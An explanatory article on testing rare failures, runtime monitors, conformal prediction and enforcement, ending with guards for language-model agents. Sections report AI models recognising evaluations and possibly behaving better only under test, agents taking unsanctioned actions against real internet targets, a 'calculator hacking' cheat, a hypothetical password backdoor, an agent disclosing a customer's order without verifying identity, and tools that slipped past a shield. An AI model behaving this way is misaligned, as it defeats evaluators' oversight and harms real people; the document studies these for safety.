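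They add that the exact recorded sequences of inputs would have to occur again, which seems a mistake. An opinion poll can be accurate even though most voters never take part, provided the pollsters choose people at random. Likewise, the old runs need only come from the same distribution as the new ones. That is still a demanding condition. It is easiest to meet for systems that return to the same initial state after each use, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do.

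Sampled runs are a reliable guide to future behavior only if neither the system nor its surroundings change. A software update can invalidate the record of past runs, and so can people who learn from it. One random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a door with a six-digit code, but a burglar who has bought the code gets in every time, even though the keypad hasn't changed. The bank's record of last year's withdrawals is therefore weak evidence of how its system will handle thieves next year.

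Finally, the arithmetic assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose the oracle detects only a fraction s of them. The tests then limit the rate of detected failures, s·p, to 3/n, so the limit on the true failure probability is

p ≤ 3/(s·n).

If the bank's fraud staff catch one failure in ten, they need ten times as many clean runs to reach the same conclusion. They would also need to know that they catch one in ten, which is difficult because the failures they miss are hard to count.

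### How many miles a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

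Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, because the typical random error in a count is about its square root. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. It drove 31 million of those miles in the last three months, and at that pace it would reach 275 million around the end of 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those 127 million miles, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would have been 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

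The record is more informative about crashes that happen more often. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. This is good evidence about serious injuries in those areas. Extending it to deaths requires assuming that the cars prevent fatal crashes about as well as they prevent other serious ones. That is plausible, but fatal crashes may differ, for instance because a larger share of them happen at high speed.

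All the assumptions behind the 3/n rule matter here too. Miles driven in warm cities are little evidence of how safely the cars drive on ice. The fleet's total also combines different versions of the software, and a new version may drive better on average but worse beside a school bus. Somebody also has to decide which crashes to count. If a speeding driver runs into a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, the taxi has been in a crash, but its software may have done nothing wrong.

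### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. The cars kept within the legal limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

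More laboratory tests would not have helped, because each car had one probability of exceeding the limits in the laboratory and another on the road. With enough passing laboratory tests, the 3/n rule can put an arbitrarily low upper bound on the first probability, but it does not bound the second.

AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody intended them to. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. The finding came from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated.

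Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows why this matters for statistics. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, replies that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

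A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, and evaluators often can't tell from the results whether it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents could reach the live internet. In its report, quoted in Willison (2026), the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. The targets were real people and organisations, though the institute knew of no resulting harm. The agents may have thought these targets were part of the exercise, or they may have known they were real and gone ahead anyway.

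An improvement can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a newer model takes fewer unsanctioned actions in the same evaluation, but also says more often that it is being tested. It may behave better everywhere, or only when it suspects a test. The number of unsanctioned actions alone can't show which is true.

The possible effect on the 3/n rule can be calculated. Take the worst case, a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test, and suppose it mistakes a fraction m of all tests for real use. Only those m·n runs contain any information about its behaviour when it thinks a situation is real, so the limit for such situations is

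3/(m·n).

With 10,000 clean tests, the usual upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model recognises 99% of them as tests, the limit rises to 3%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Realistic tests can therefore be worth more than a larger number of artificial ones. Testers can't measure the share of tests the model recognises just by counting how often it mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

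### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

The most realistic inputs come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a method that starts from a random sample of conversations with a model already in use. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it finds serve as forecasts for the new model. After the release, the researchers measure the real rates in the same way. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had begun to use the method alongside its other checks.

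Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their main forecasts, which were for GPT-5.4, before looking at the real rates. They compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did a rate that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 go up or down? | right in 12 of 13 cases; challenging prompts: 7 of 13 |
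| How closely did forecast and real rates agree? | usually within a factor of 2 to 5; correlation 0.91 on a logarithmic scale |
| Were the GPT-5.4 forecasts better than assuming no change since the last model? | closer for 11 of 20 kinds, but not better on average |
| What was the worst error for GPT-5.4? | 1.7 cases forecast per 100,000 replies; 35.2 observed |

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was a strong alternative to the simulation because many rates had changed little. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, and the simulation was closer than this assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

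The worst error, a 21-fold underestimate, concerned a way of cheating that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, for example in how the model's tools responded. Using conversations with an older model mattered much less, although a mismatched operational profile is the usual worry with sampled evidence. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

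Models also showed signs of suspecting an evaluation much less often in the simulated conversations than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use. This makes a large gap between their behaviour in tests and in use less likely, though they could still recognise an evaluation without showing it.

The main study covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, and only one reply in each. It excludes business customers and the coding agent Codex. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 clean conversations. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion conversations, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about one such failure daily.

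Testers can establish lower failure rates with the same number of runs if they know which kinds of conversation are dangerous. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemicals. If a model safely handles 3,000 random conversations of this kind, its failure probability on them is at most 0.1%, so they add at most one failure per ten million conversations to the overall rate. Establishing the same limit by sampling from all conversations would take 30 million of them. Testers must be able to recognise the dangerous conversations and know how common they are, and the result doesn't measure failures in other conversations.

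Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating a probability instead of recording a pass or fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the millionth attempt. For each question in a small sample, they estimate the probability of a dangerous answer, even when it is tiny. The highest probability in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. They extend this trend to forecast the highest probability in sets of questions up to a thousand times larger than the one they tested. Most of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

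Such a forecast can warn of failures that no test has yet produced, which the 3/n rule cannot do. But it works only if the riskiest questions follow the same trend as the rest. If a saboteur has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret password, the probability of misbehavior may be practically zero for every prompt without it. The trend across those prompts then wrongly suggests that the model is safe.

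## What a monitor can decide by watching one run

If a saboteur has trained a model to give a dangerous answer to a secret password, tests will probably miss it. But if somebody types the password after release, a monitor, which is a program that watches the model in use, may still detect the answer. A monitor reads a run as it happens and reports whether a property holds, fails or is undecided. Runtime verification means generating monitors from formal specifications and running them alongside the system.

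A model checker examines every run that a system can produce, while a monitor examines only the current one. Checking one run is usually far easier and does not require a model of the system, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A monitor watching the shared bank account for overdrafts has to store only the balance, however many cash machines the bank installs. But its verdict is valid only for the runs it has observed, as Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) note in *The complexity of being monitorable*. On a quiet day, the original cash machines produce no overdraft and the monitor reports none, although the fault remains.

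A monitor does the same job as a test oracle, but on inputs that customers send rather than ones a tester chooses. Because it works in real use, nobody has to guess the operational profile, but it may detect an overdraft only after the money has gone.

### Three verdicts

Let α be the finite sequence of events that the monitor has seen so far. Bauer and colleagues define its verdict on a property P as follows:

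- true, if αβ is in P for every infinite continuation β
- false, if αβ is in P for no infinite continuation β
- undecided, if αβ is in P for some continuations and not for others.

A verdict of true or false is final because it holds however the run continues, so the monitor can stop.

| Requirement | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| the balance never falls below zero | no | yes |
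| the bank answers some request | yes | no |
| the bank eventually answers every request | no | no |
| the bank answers every request within 30 seconds | no | yes |
| no thread starts until the program has initialised | yes | yes |

The first requirement is a safety property, so one overdraft refutes it, but a record without overdrafts does not confirm it. The second requirement is confirmed by a single answer, but no silence, however long, refutes it.

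A monitor can never decide the third requirement. Waiting cannot refute it either, and no number of answers confirms it, because the bank may ignore the next request forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) conclude in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that no monitor will ever be useful for a requirement of this form. The 30-second deadline in the fourth row makes the requirement a safety property again. But an answer after 31 seconds satisfies the original version and violates the new one, so somebody at the bank has to decide whether 30 seconds is the right limit.

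The last row is an example that Bauer and colleagues take from C++, where a program may start threads (parts that run in parallel) before it has set up the resources they share. If a thread starts before initialisation finishes, the monitor reports a violation. If initialisation finishes first, the monitor confirms the requirement and can switch off.

The table assumes that the monitor has no information about the system and must allow for every sequence of events. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, also considers monitors that use a model of the system, which can sometimes decide more. Suppose the model rules out withdrawals from a closed account. When a customer closes her account with ten dollars in it, the monitor can confirm that the balance never falls below zero. That verdict may be wrong if the model is inaccurate, for example because the bank can still charge a fee to a closed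 account.

### Which properties are worth monitoring

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave the first formal definition of a monitorable property in 2006. According to *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), they defined it relative to α, the part of the run the monitor has already seen. A property is monitorable after α if some finite continuation of α would lead to a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if this holds after every α, so it is always worth continuing to watch.

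Under a weaker definition, which Amjad and colleagues say people often attribute to Pnueli and Zaks, a property is monitorable if a verdict is still possible after at least one α. The requirement "the bank closes the account on the first day, or it eventually answers every request" meets this definition but not the stricter one. The monitor can confirm the requirement if the bank closes the account on the first day. If the account is still open after that, only the part about answers remains, and the monitor will never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a sequence of events "good" if it confirms the property, "bad" if it refutes it, and "ugly" if no verdict is possible after it.

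All safety properties are monitorable in the stricter sense, but so are some others. One example is "the bank answers some request, or the telephone line never fails". An answer confirms it, and an answer is always possible, so watching is always worthwhile. But if the bank never answers, the monitor stays undecided forever, both when the line fails, which violates the requirement, and when it never fails, which satisfies it. With a safety property, by contrast, every run that never triggers an alarm satisfies the property.

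Some researchers therefore use stricter definitions of monitorability. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* discusses the requirement that a system never fails and eventually succeeds. This requirement is monitorable under the definition attributed to Pnueli and Zaks, because a failure refutes it, but not under several others. A monitor misses every violation in which the system runs forever without failing or succeeding.

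Many requirements that engineers write are not monitorable at all. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 temporal formulas from a collection of real specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always reported "undecided". The other 54 were monitorable in the stricter sense.

Bauer and colleagues also proposed splitting the undecided verdict in two to make monitors more useful for such formulas. The monitor reports "possibly false" while a customer is waiting for an answer and "possibly true" when nobody is. Unlike the final verdicts, these can change with every event. The bank's staff can use them to see whether anyone is waiting, which is probably what they wanted to know.

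### Building a monitor

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any formula of temporal logic into a monitor:

1. Translate the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that have it. Do the same for the negation of the property.
2. For each state of the two automata, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite run from there. If it accepts none, mark the state as empty.
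3. Make both automata deterministic. If an automaton can move to several states after the same event, the new version keeps track of the whole set of states it might be in.
4. Run the two automata side by side. If the one for the property can only be in empty states, the verdict is false. If the one for the negation can only be in empty states, the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.
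5. Merge states that lead to the same verdicts whatever happens next.

As an example, take the requirement that the bank answers every request within two steps. At each step a request arrives, the bank sends an answer, or nothing happens. One answer settles all the waiting requests. The automaton for this property needs four states:

```
          request             no answer            no answer
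  idle ------------> 2 left ------------> 1 left ------------> late
   ^                   |                    |
   |      answer       |       answer       |
   +-------------------+--------------------+
```

Each number is how many steps the bank has left to answer the oldest waiting request. "No answer" covers both a step in which nothing happens and one in which another request arrives. Only a request moves the automaton out of the idle state, and once it enters "late" it stays there. The automaton accepts the runs that avoid "late", so that state is empty. The other three states are not empty, because from each of them the bank can answer any waiting request at once and then receive no more.

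The automaton for the negation has to find a request that the bank leaves unanswered for two steps. The run so far doesn't show which request that will be, so the automaton chooses one nondeterministically. It starts in a state called "watching", where it can stay indefinitely. Whenever a request arrives, it can leave this state and count the steps until the bank answers. If the answer arrives in time, that choice does not lead to acceptance. If two steps pass without an answer, the automaton accepts the run, whatever happens afterwards.

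The deterministic version tracks all these possibilities at once, and "watching" is always among them. From "watching", the automaton still accepts some runs, since the bank may ignore the next request, so the verdict can never be "true". Run side by side, the two automata can reach eight combinations of states. Four of these are versions of "late", and two others differ only in whether a second request is waiting behind one that has a single step left. Merging the combinations that behave alike leaves four states. The monitor is therefore the machine in the drawing, with the verdict "false" in the state "late" and "undecided" in the others.

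Here is a sample run:

| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | idle | undecided |
| 2 | request | 2 left | undecided |
| 3 | nothing | 1 left | undecided |
| 4 | answer | idle | undecided |
| 5 | request | 2 left | undecided |
| 6 | request | 1 left | undecided |
| 7 | nothing | late | false |
| 8 | answer | late | false |

The answer at step 8 is in time for the second of the two requests but one step too late for the first.

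In this example, a programmer could have drawn the monitor without the procedure. The search for empty states is more useful when requirements interact. If somebody adds the requirement that the bank never sends an answer, no continuation can satisfy both requirements once the first request arrives, so the monitor reports a violation immediately instead of two steps later. The procedure always produces a monitor that reports a verdict as early as possible.

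Combining the verdicts of separate monitors can leave a property undecided even when it is already certain to hold. Amjad and colleagues give an example of the form "P is true at some moment, or P is false at some moment". This is certain before the run begins, but monitors for its two halves would both start out undecided.

The monitor can become very large. Translating a formula of length n into an automaton can produce a number of states exponential in n, and making the automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. In the worst case, the number of states grows roughly like

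2^(2ⁿ),

which for n = 6 is already about 18 quintillion. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi proved that for some formulas no smaller deterministic machine would do. One can avoid the second increase by leaving the automata as they are and calculating the set of possible states during the run, at the cost of more work for each event.

In practice, the monitor's size is rarely a problem. For the 54 monitorable formulas that Bauer and colleagues tried, the number of states in the monitor was about the same as the length of the formula. In *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022), a similar kind of monitor took time exponential in the length of the formula to build, but then processed each event in about a microsecond.

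To check a real deadline of thirty seconds, a monitor also needs a clock. The bank violates the deadline by doing nothing, so a monitor that reacts only to messages would not report the violation until the next message arrived. Bauer and colleagues extended their procedure to requirements about time, but *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) reports that studies of whether such requirements are monitorable first appeared in 2025.

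### Missing and delayed events

A monitor's verdict depends on the events that reach it. Suppose the network loses the record of the answer at step 4 in the sample run. The monitor then receives no answer for two steps and reports a violation that didn't happen. If the network instead loses the record of the request at step 5, the monitor receives only the request at step 6 and its answer at step 8, and misses the real violation.

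If the monitor detects that a record is missing, it can consider every event that the record could have contained. With the record of step 4 lost, the monitor could be in either "idle" or "late", so it gives no verdict yet. The next three events lead from "idle" to "late", so at step 7 "late" is the only possible state and the monitor reports a violation. This verdict is correct, although the monitor can no longer determine which deadline the bank missed.

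Delays cause a similar problem. Suppose the bank answers after 29 seconds and the record reaches the monitor five seconds later. If no record takes more than ten seconds to arrive, the monitor can wait until 40 seconds have passed and then check the times written on the records. This works only if the clocks agree, and the monitor reports every violation ten seconds late. If there is no limit on the delay and records can overtake one another, the monitor can never refute the requirement, because the record of a punctual answer may still be on its way.

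Some events are never recorded. For example, banknotes may jam inside a cash machine while the monitor receives only the messages between the machine and the bank. Under Bollig's rule, an observer knows something if it is true in every run that fits the observations so far. If the machine always sends a cancellation one step after a jam, and never otherwise, the monitor can detect the jam one step later. If the cancellation can take any length of time, the monitor will eventually detect the jam, but there is no limit on how long this takes. If the machine sends nothing unusual after a jam, no monitor that receives only these messages can tell runs with a jam from runs without one.

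Engineers can tell which of these cases applies by analysing a model of the machine in advance. Watching a run isn't enough, because in the last case a jammed machine and a working one send the monitor the same messages.

### Requirements that compare runs

Sometimes the bank wants to hide something from an observer. Suppose a customer threatened by a robber can enter a special PIN that makes the machine pay out as usual but silently alerts the police. The robber can see the screen and must not be able to tell that the customer has raised the alarm. Bollig calls this kind of secrecy opacity. It requires that for every run with an alarm, some possible run without one looks the same to the robber up to that moment.

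Suppose the screen displays "please wait" for five seconds after the alarm. If the machine sometimes does this during ordinary withdrawals, the robber learns nothing, but if it does so only after an alarm, the robber can tell there was one and the customer is in danger. Whether the run reveals the alarm depends on what the machine might have done in other runs, so a monitor cannot decide this even if it records every detail of the run. Given a finite-state model of the machine, a program can decide whether the machine keeps alarms secret, but this problem is PSPACE-complete.

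Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each defined as the set of all its runs. A common example is the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

A monitor can detect some violations of this requirement by storing earlier runs and comparing each new run with them. Suppose a cash machine takes one second to reject a PIN whose first digit is wrong, and two seconds if the first digit is right. Neither delay looks suspicious by itself. But if two customers both type 4711, and the machine rejects one after one second and the other after two, the two runs together prove that the delay leaks information about their secret PINs. Even many matching pairs would not prove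 that the machine is free of leaks, because the next pair may differ. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since a thousand stored runs form almost half a million pairs.

A requirement that something be possible also concerns runs other than the one observed. If the bank promises that customers can always cancel a withdrawal, a run in which nobody presses "cancel" is no evidence that the button works.

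### Monitors without a specification

The bank has no formula that defines a suspicious withdrawal, but it can use an anomaly detector, which learns from past withdrawals what is normal and scores how unusual each new one is. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An alarm means only that the withdrawal is unusual, and a withdrawal by a customer on holiday may score higher than one by a careful thief.

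Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one withdrawal in 10,000 is a theft, and the detector catches 90% of thefts but also flags 1% of honest withdrawals. In a million withdrawals, it catches 90 of the 100 thefts and flags 9,999 honest withdrawals, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is for a theft.

The bank can choose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. It collects the scores of n honest withdrawals that it did not use to train the detector. To limit the probability of a false alarm to ε, it sorts these scores and sets the threshold at number

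(n + 1)(1 − ε),

counting from the lowest and rounding up if necessary. With 99 scores and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new honest withdrawal can exceed it only if its score is among the five highest of all 100. If the new withdrawal is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the probability of this is at most 5 in 100.

This argument does not depend on how the detector calculates its scores or how the scores are distributed. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, treats conformal prediction as a borderline formal method. The technique falls outside the textbook definition, but it produces a guarantee that others can check.

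The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch any thieves. A detector that gave every withdrawal a random score would satisfy it, and would catch about 5% of thefts by chance. The limit is also an average over all honest customers. If 2% of honest withdrawals take place abroad, a detector with a 1% limit could flag half of those and no other honest withdrawals.

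The limit is also an average over the sets of scores the bank could have collected. With 99 scores, the true false alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, because the bank may have happened to collect unusually high or low scores. With 9,999 scores, the typical difference is only about 0.2 points. To promise at most one false alarm in a million honest withdrawals, the bank needs at least 999,999 scores, because with fewer the formula requires a score higher than any the bank has collected.

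The same method can put a margin of error around a forecast. Suppose a self-driving car predicts where each pedestrian will be one second later, and engineers record how far off 99 of these predictions were. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the next prediction contains the pedestrian with at least 95% probability. A monitor can then raise an alarm before anything bad happens if the car's planned path crosses the circle.

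Ferrando (2025) suggests in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models could also help monitors predict events, for instance that a car will probably brake when someone stands near a crossing. He recommends that the monitor rely only on observed events if a prediction seems unreliable.

### When the environment changes

Conformal prediction assumes that the collected scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. This is slightly weaker than assuming they are independent and come from the same distribution. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next.

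Open systems often violate this assumption. The bank may collect its scores in winter, but its customers may travel more in summer and make more unusual withdrawals. The new scores then tend to rank above the old ones, and the detector may flag 30% of honest withdrawals instead of 5%. Similarly, a car's forecasts may have small errors near office buildings and much larger ones outside a school at lunchtime.

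A small change can raise the probability of a false alarm only slightly. Suppose the collected scores are independent draws from one distribution and the new score is an independent draw from another. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the two distributions, the probability of a false alarm is at most ε + δ. But the bank rarely knows δ in advance, and it has no data to estimate δ for a kind of customer it has never had before.

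If thieves learn to make withdrawals that look ordinary, the bank will catch fewer of them. The guarantee on the rate of false alarms will still hold, because the honest customers' scores stay the same.

A method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 deals with change by adjusting the detector continually. Each false alarm makes the detector less sensitive, and each honest withdrawal that passes without an alarm makes it slightly more sensitive. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the steps down are 19 times as large as the steps up. Since the sensitivity stays within fixed limits, the steps must nearly cancel out in the long run, which happens only if about 5% of honest withdrawals cause an alarm. This holds however the environment changes, even without exchangeability.

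The method needs quick feedback on whether each alarm was justified. A car can measure where the pedestrian went a second later, but a bank may have to wait weeks until a customer notices a theft on her statement. The 5% is also an average over time, so a car's forecasts could be wrong outside every school as long as they are accurate enough elsewhere.

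## Monitors that intervene

In runtime enforcement, a monitor checks each action before it takes effect and can block, change or replace it. For example, a monitor between a bank's cash machines and its accounts can block a withdrawal that would overdraw an account. If the monitor only reported overdrafts, the bank would have to recover money that had already gone. But false alarms do more harm when the monitor can block withdrawals, because they keep customers from their own money.

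### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties. Suppose the monitor enforces a property P, meaning that it never disturbs a run in P and stops every run outside P. It stops any run outside P after reading some finite beginning α. Since it has no information about what comes next, it would also stop every other run that begins with α. It never disturbs a run in P, so no run that begins with α is in P. Every violation of P is therefore beyond repair after finitely many steps, which is the definition of a safety property.

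According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the monitor must also get control at every event that matters to the rule, and it must be impossible to tamper with.

Halting does not enforce every safety property, though. Suppose the bank allows overdrafts as long as the customer repays them by midnight. At one minute to midnight, the monitor can detect that a violation is coming, but stopping the bank's computer doesn't repay the money. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the condition for halting to work: nothing bad may happen at any earlier point of a run that complies with the rule. A run in which the customer overdraws at noon and repays at six breaks this condition, because stopping it at one o'clock would leave the debt unpaid.

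Halting is also crude, since one attempted overdraft would shut down every machine. *Edit Automata* describes monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor can suppress one customer's withdrawal and let the other customers continue. If a customer has savings, it could also insert a transfer from them to repay her overdraft just before midnight.

A monitor can enforce some liveness properties by suppressing an action and inserting it later. Suppose every payout must eventually appear in the bank's ledger. The monitor holds back each payout until the program writes the ledger entry, then releases both. If the program never writes the entry, the monitor never releases the money, so no payout goes unrecorded. This works only if the program can continue while the payout is held. If it writes the entry only after the machine confirms that the notes have come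 out, the program and the monitor wait for each other forever.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor that blocks an action in a moving car has to supply another action in its place. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this with a second controller. A complex, unverified controller normally drives the car, while a simple, verified one can do little more than stop it. A decision module, also verified, switches control to the simple controller while it can still stop the car safely.

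Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. After the switch, half a second passes at constant speed before the brakes act. As with the self-driving car earlier, the stopping distance is the sum of the distances covered during the delay and while braking:

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The switch must therefore come at least 50 metres before an obstacle.

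In practice the switch must come slightly earlier, because the decision module checks the distance only at intervals. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller can accelerate by 3 m/s². Before the next check, a car moving at 20 m/s may travel two metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 51.4 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch if the obstacle is less than about 53.4 metres away.

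| Part of the argument | How engineers can support it |
|---|---|
| Under the stated conditions, the car stops within 50 metres | proof from the equations of motion |
| The decision module switches in time | proof about its program |
| The simple controller keeps braking until the car stands still | proof about its program |
| The complex controller cannot block the switch | partly proof about the operating system, partly an assumption about the hardware |
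| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | assumption, supported by measurements |
| The sensors never overestimate the distance | assumption, supported by measurements |
| The obstacle does not move towards the car or first appear closer than the switching distance | assumption about the street |

Nobody has to prove that the complex controller drives well. It can be a neural network that its developers replace every week, and the safety argument stays the same as long as the car's possible acceleration doesn't change. But if one of the proofs' assumptions is false, the car may crash despite them. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 50 metres hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h.

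The assumptions also determine how useful the car is. If the module treats the car ahead as a stationary obstacle, it will not allow a gap of less than about 53 metres at this speed. If the engineers can assume that the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and never brakes harder than 8 m/s², that car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the minimum gap shrinks by 25 metres. But safety then depends on this added assumption, which fails if the car ahead hits a wall.

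### Shields for learned controllers

A shield checks a learned controller's individual actions and replaces only the unsafe ones. For the same car, the shield allows an action if the car could still stop before the obstacle afterwards. Suppose the obstacle is 60 metres away and each action lasts half a second. If the controller holds its speed at 20 m/s, the car ends up 50 metres from the obstacle, exactly the distance it needs to stop, so the shield allows the action. If the controller accelerates by 2 m/s², the car ends up 49.75 metres away at 21 m/s and needs 54.6 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the action.

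For systems with finitely many states, a program can calculate the shield from a model of the environment. It marks every state in which the bad thing has happened. It then marks each state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one action that the shield allows, so a system that starts in one never runs out of safe actions. This guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the environment can do.

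*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar shield around a language model that plans medical evacuations. The shield tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the resulting state obeys the rules. One rule forbids an aircraft with protective medical markings to carry ammunition across the front line. The cargo form may look harmless while a free-text note mentions the ammunition, so the shield has to combine the note with the aircraft's markings and position. A planner that had not been given the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the shield and in none with it. About four in five missions in which the shield refused an action still ended in a permitted outcome.

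These were simulations, and the part that reads free text only looks for words on a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues also found three tools that could put records where the rules forbade them without triggering the relevant check. They conclude that complete enforcement depends on both the rules and the agent's tools.

### One tool call, from policy to decision

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to look up an order or send a refund. These calls are a natural place for a monitor to intervene. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call against formal rules before it goes out.

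One example comes from an online shop whose written policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. A customer named Sofia Li wanted to return a camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks the agent's calls against a written policy, looked up her order and disclosed its details without confirming her identity.

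Agent-C uses a formal version of the policy. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    an earlier call find_user_id_by_email(...)
    must have returned the owner of the order
```

When the model proposes to look up the order, Agent-C does the following:

1. It asks the shop's database who owns the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls.
3. It translates the record and the rule into a logical formula.
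4. It asks a solver whether any continuation of the record could satisfy the rule.

The record contains no earlier identification, and no later call can change that, so the answer is no. Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

| Proposed call | Earlier identification | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| look up Sofia's order | none | reject |
| find the user with Sofia's email address | none | allow; the tool returns Sofia's user ID |
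| look up Sofia's order | Sofia | allow |
| look up another customer's order | Sofia | reject |

The formal rule differs from the written policy in several ways. It accepts only email, so on its own it would reject a customer who had identified herself by name and zip code. It covers only one tool, while the policy covers every task. It also checks whether someone has supplied Sofia's email address, which her neighbour may know, rather than whether that person is Sofia.

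### What the benchmarks measure

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service conversations. They compared it with DynaGuard and with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules when particular actions come up. These are the results for 115 ordinary retail tasks:

| Model and guard | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
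| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

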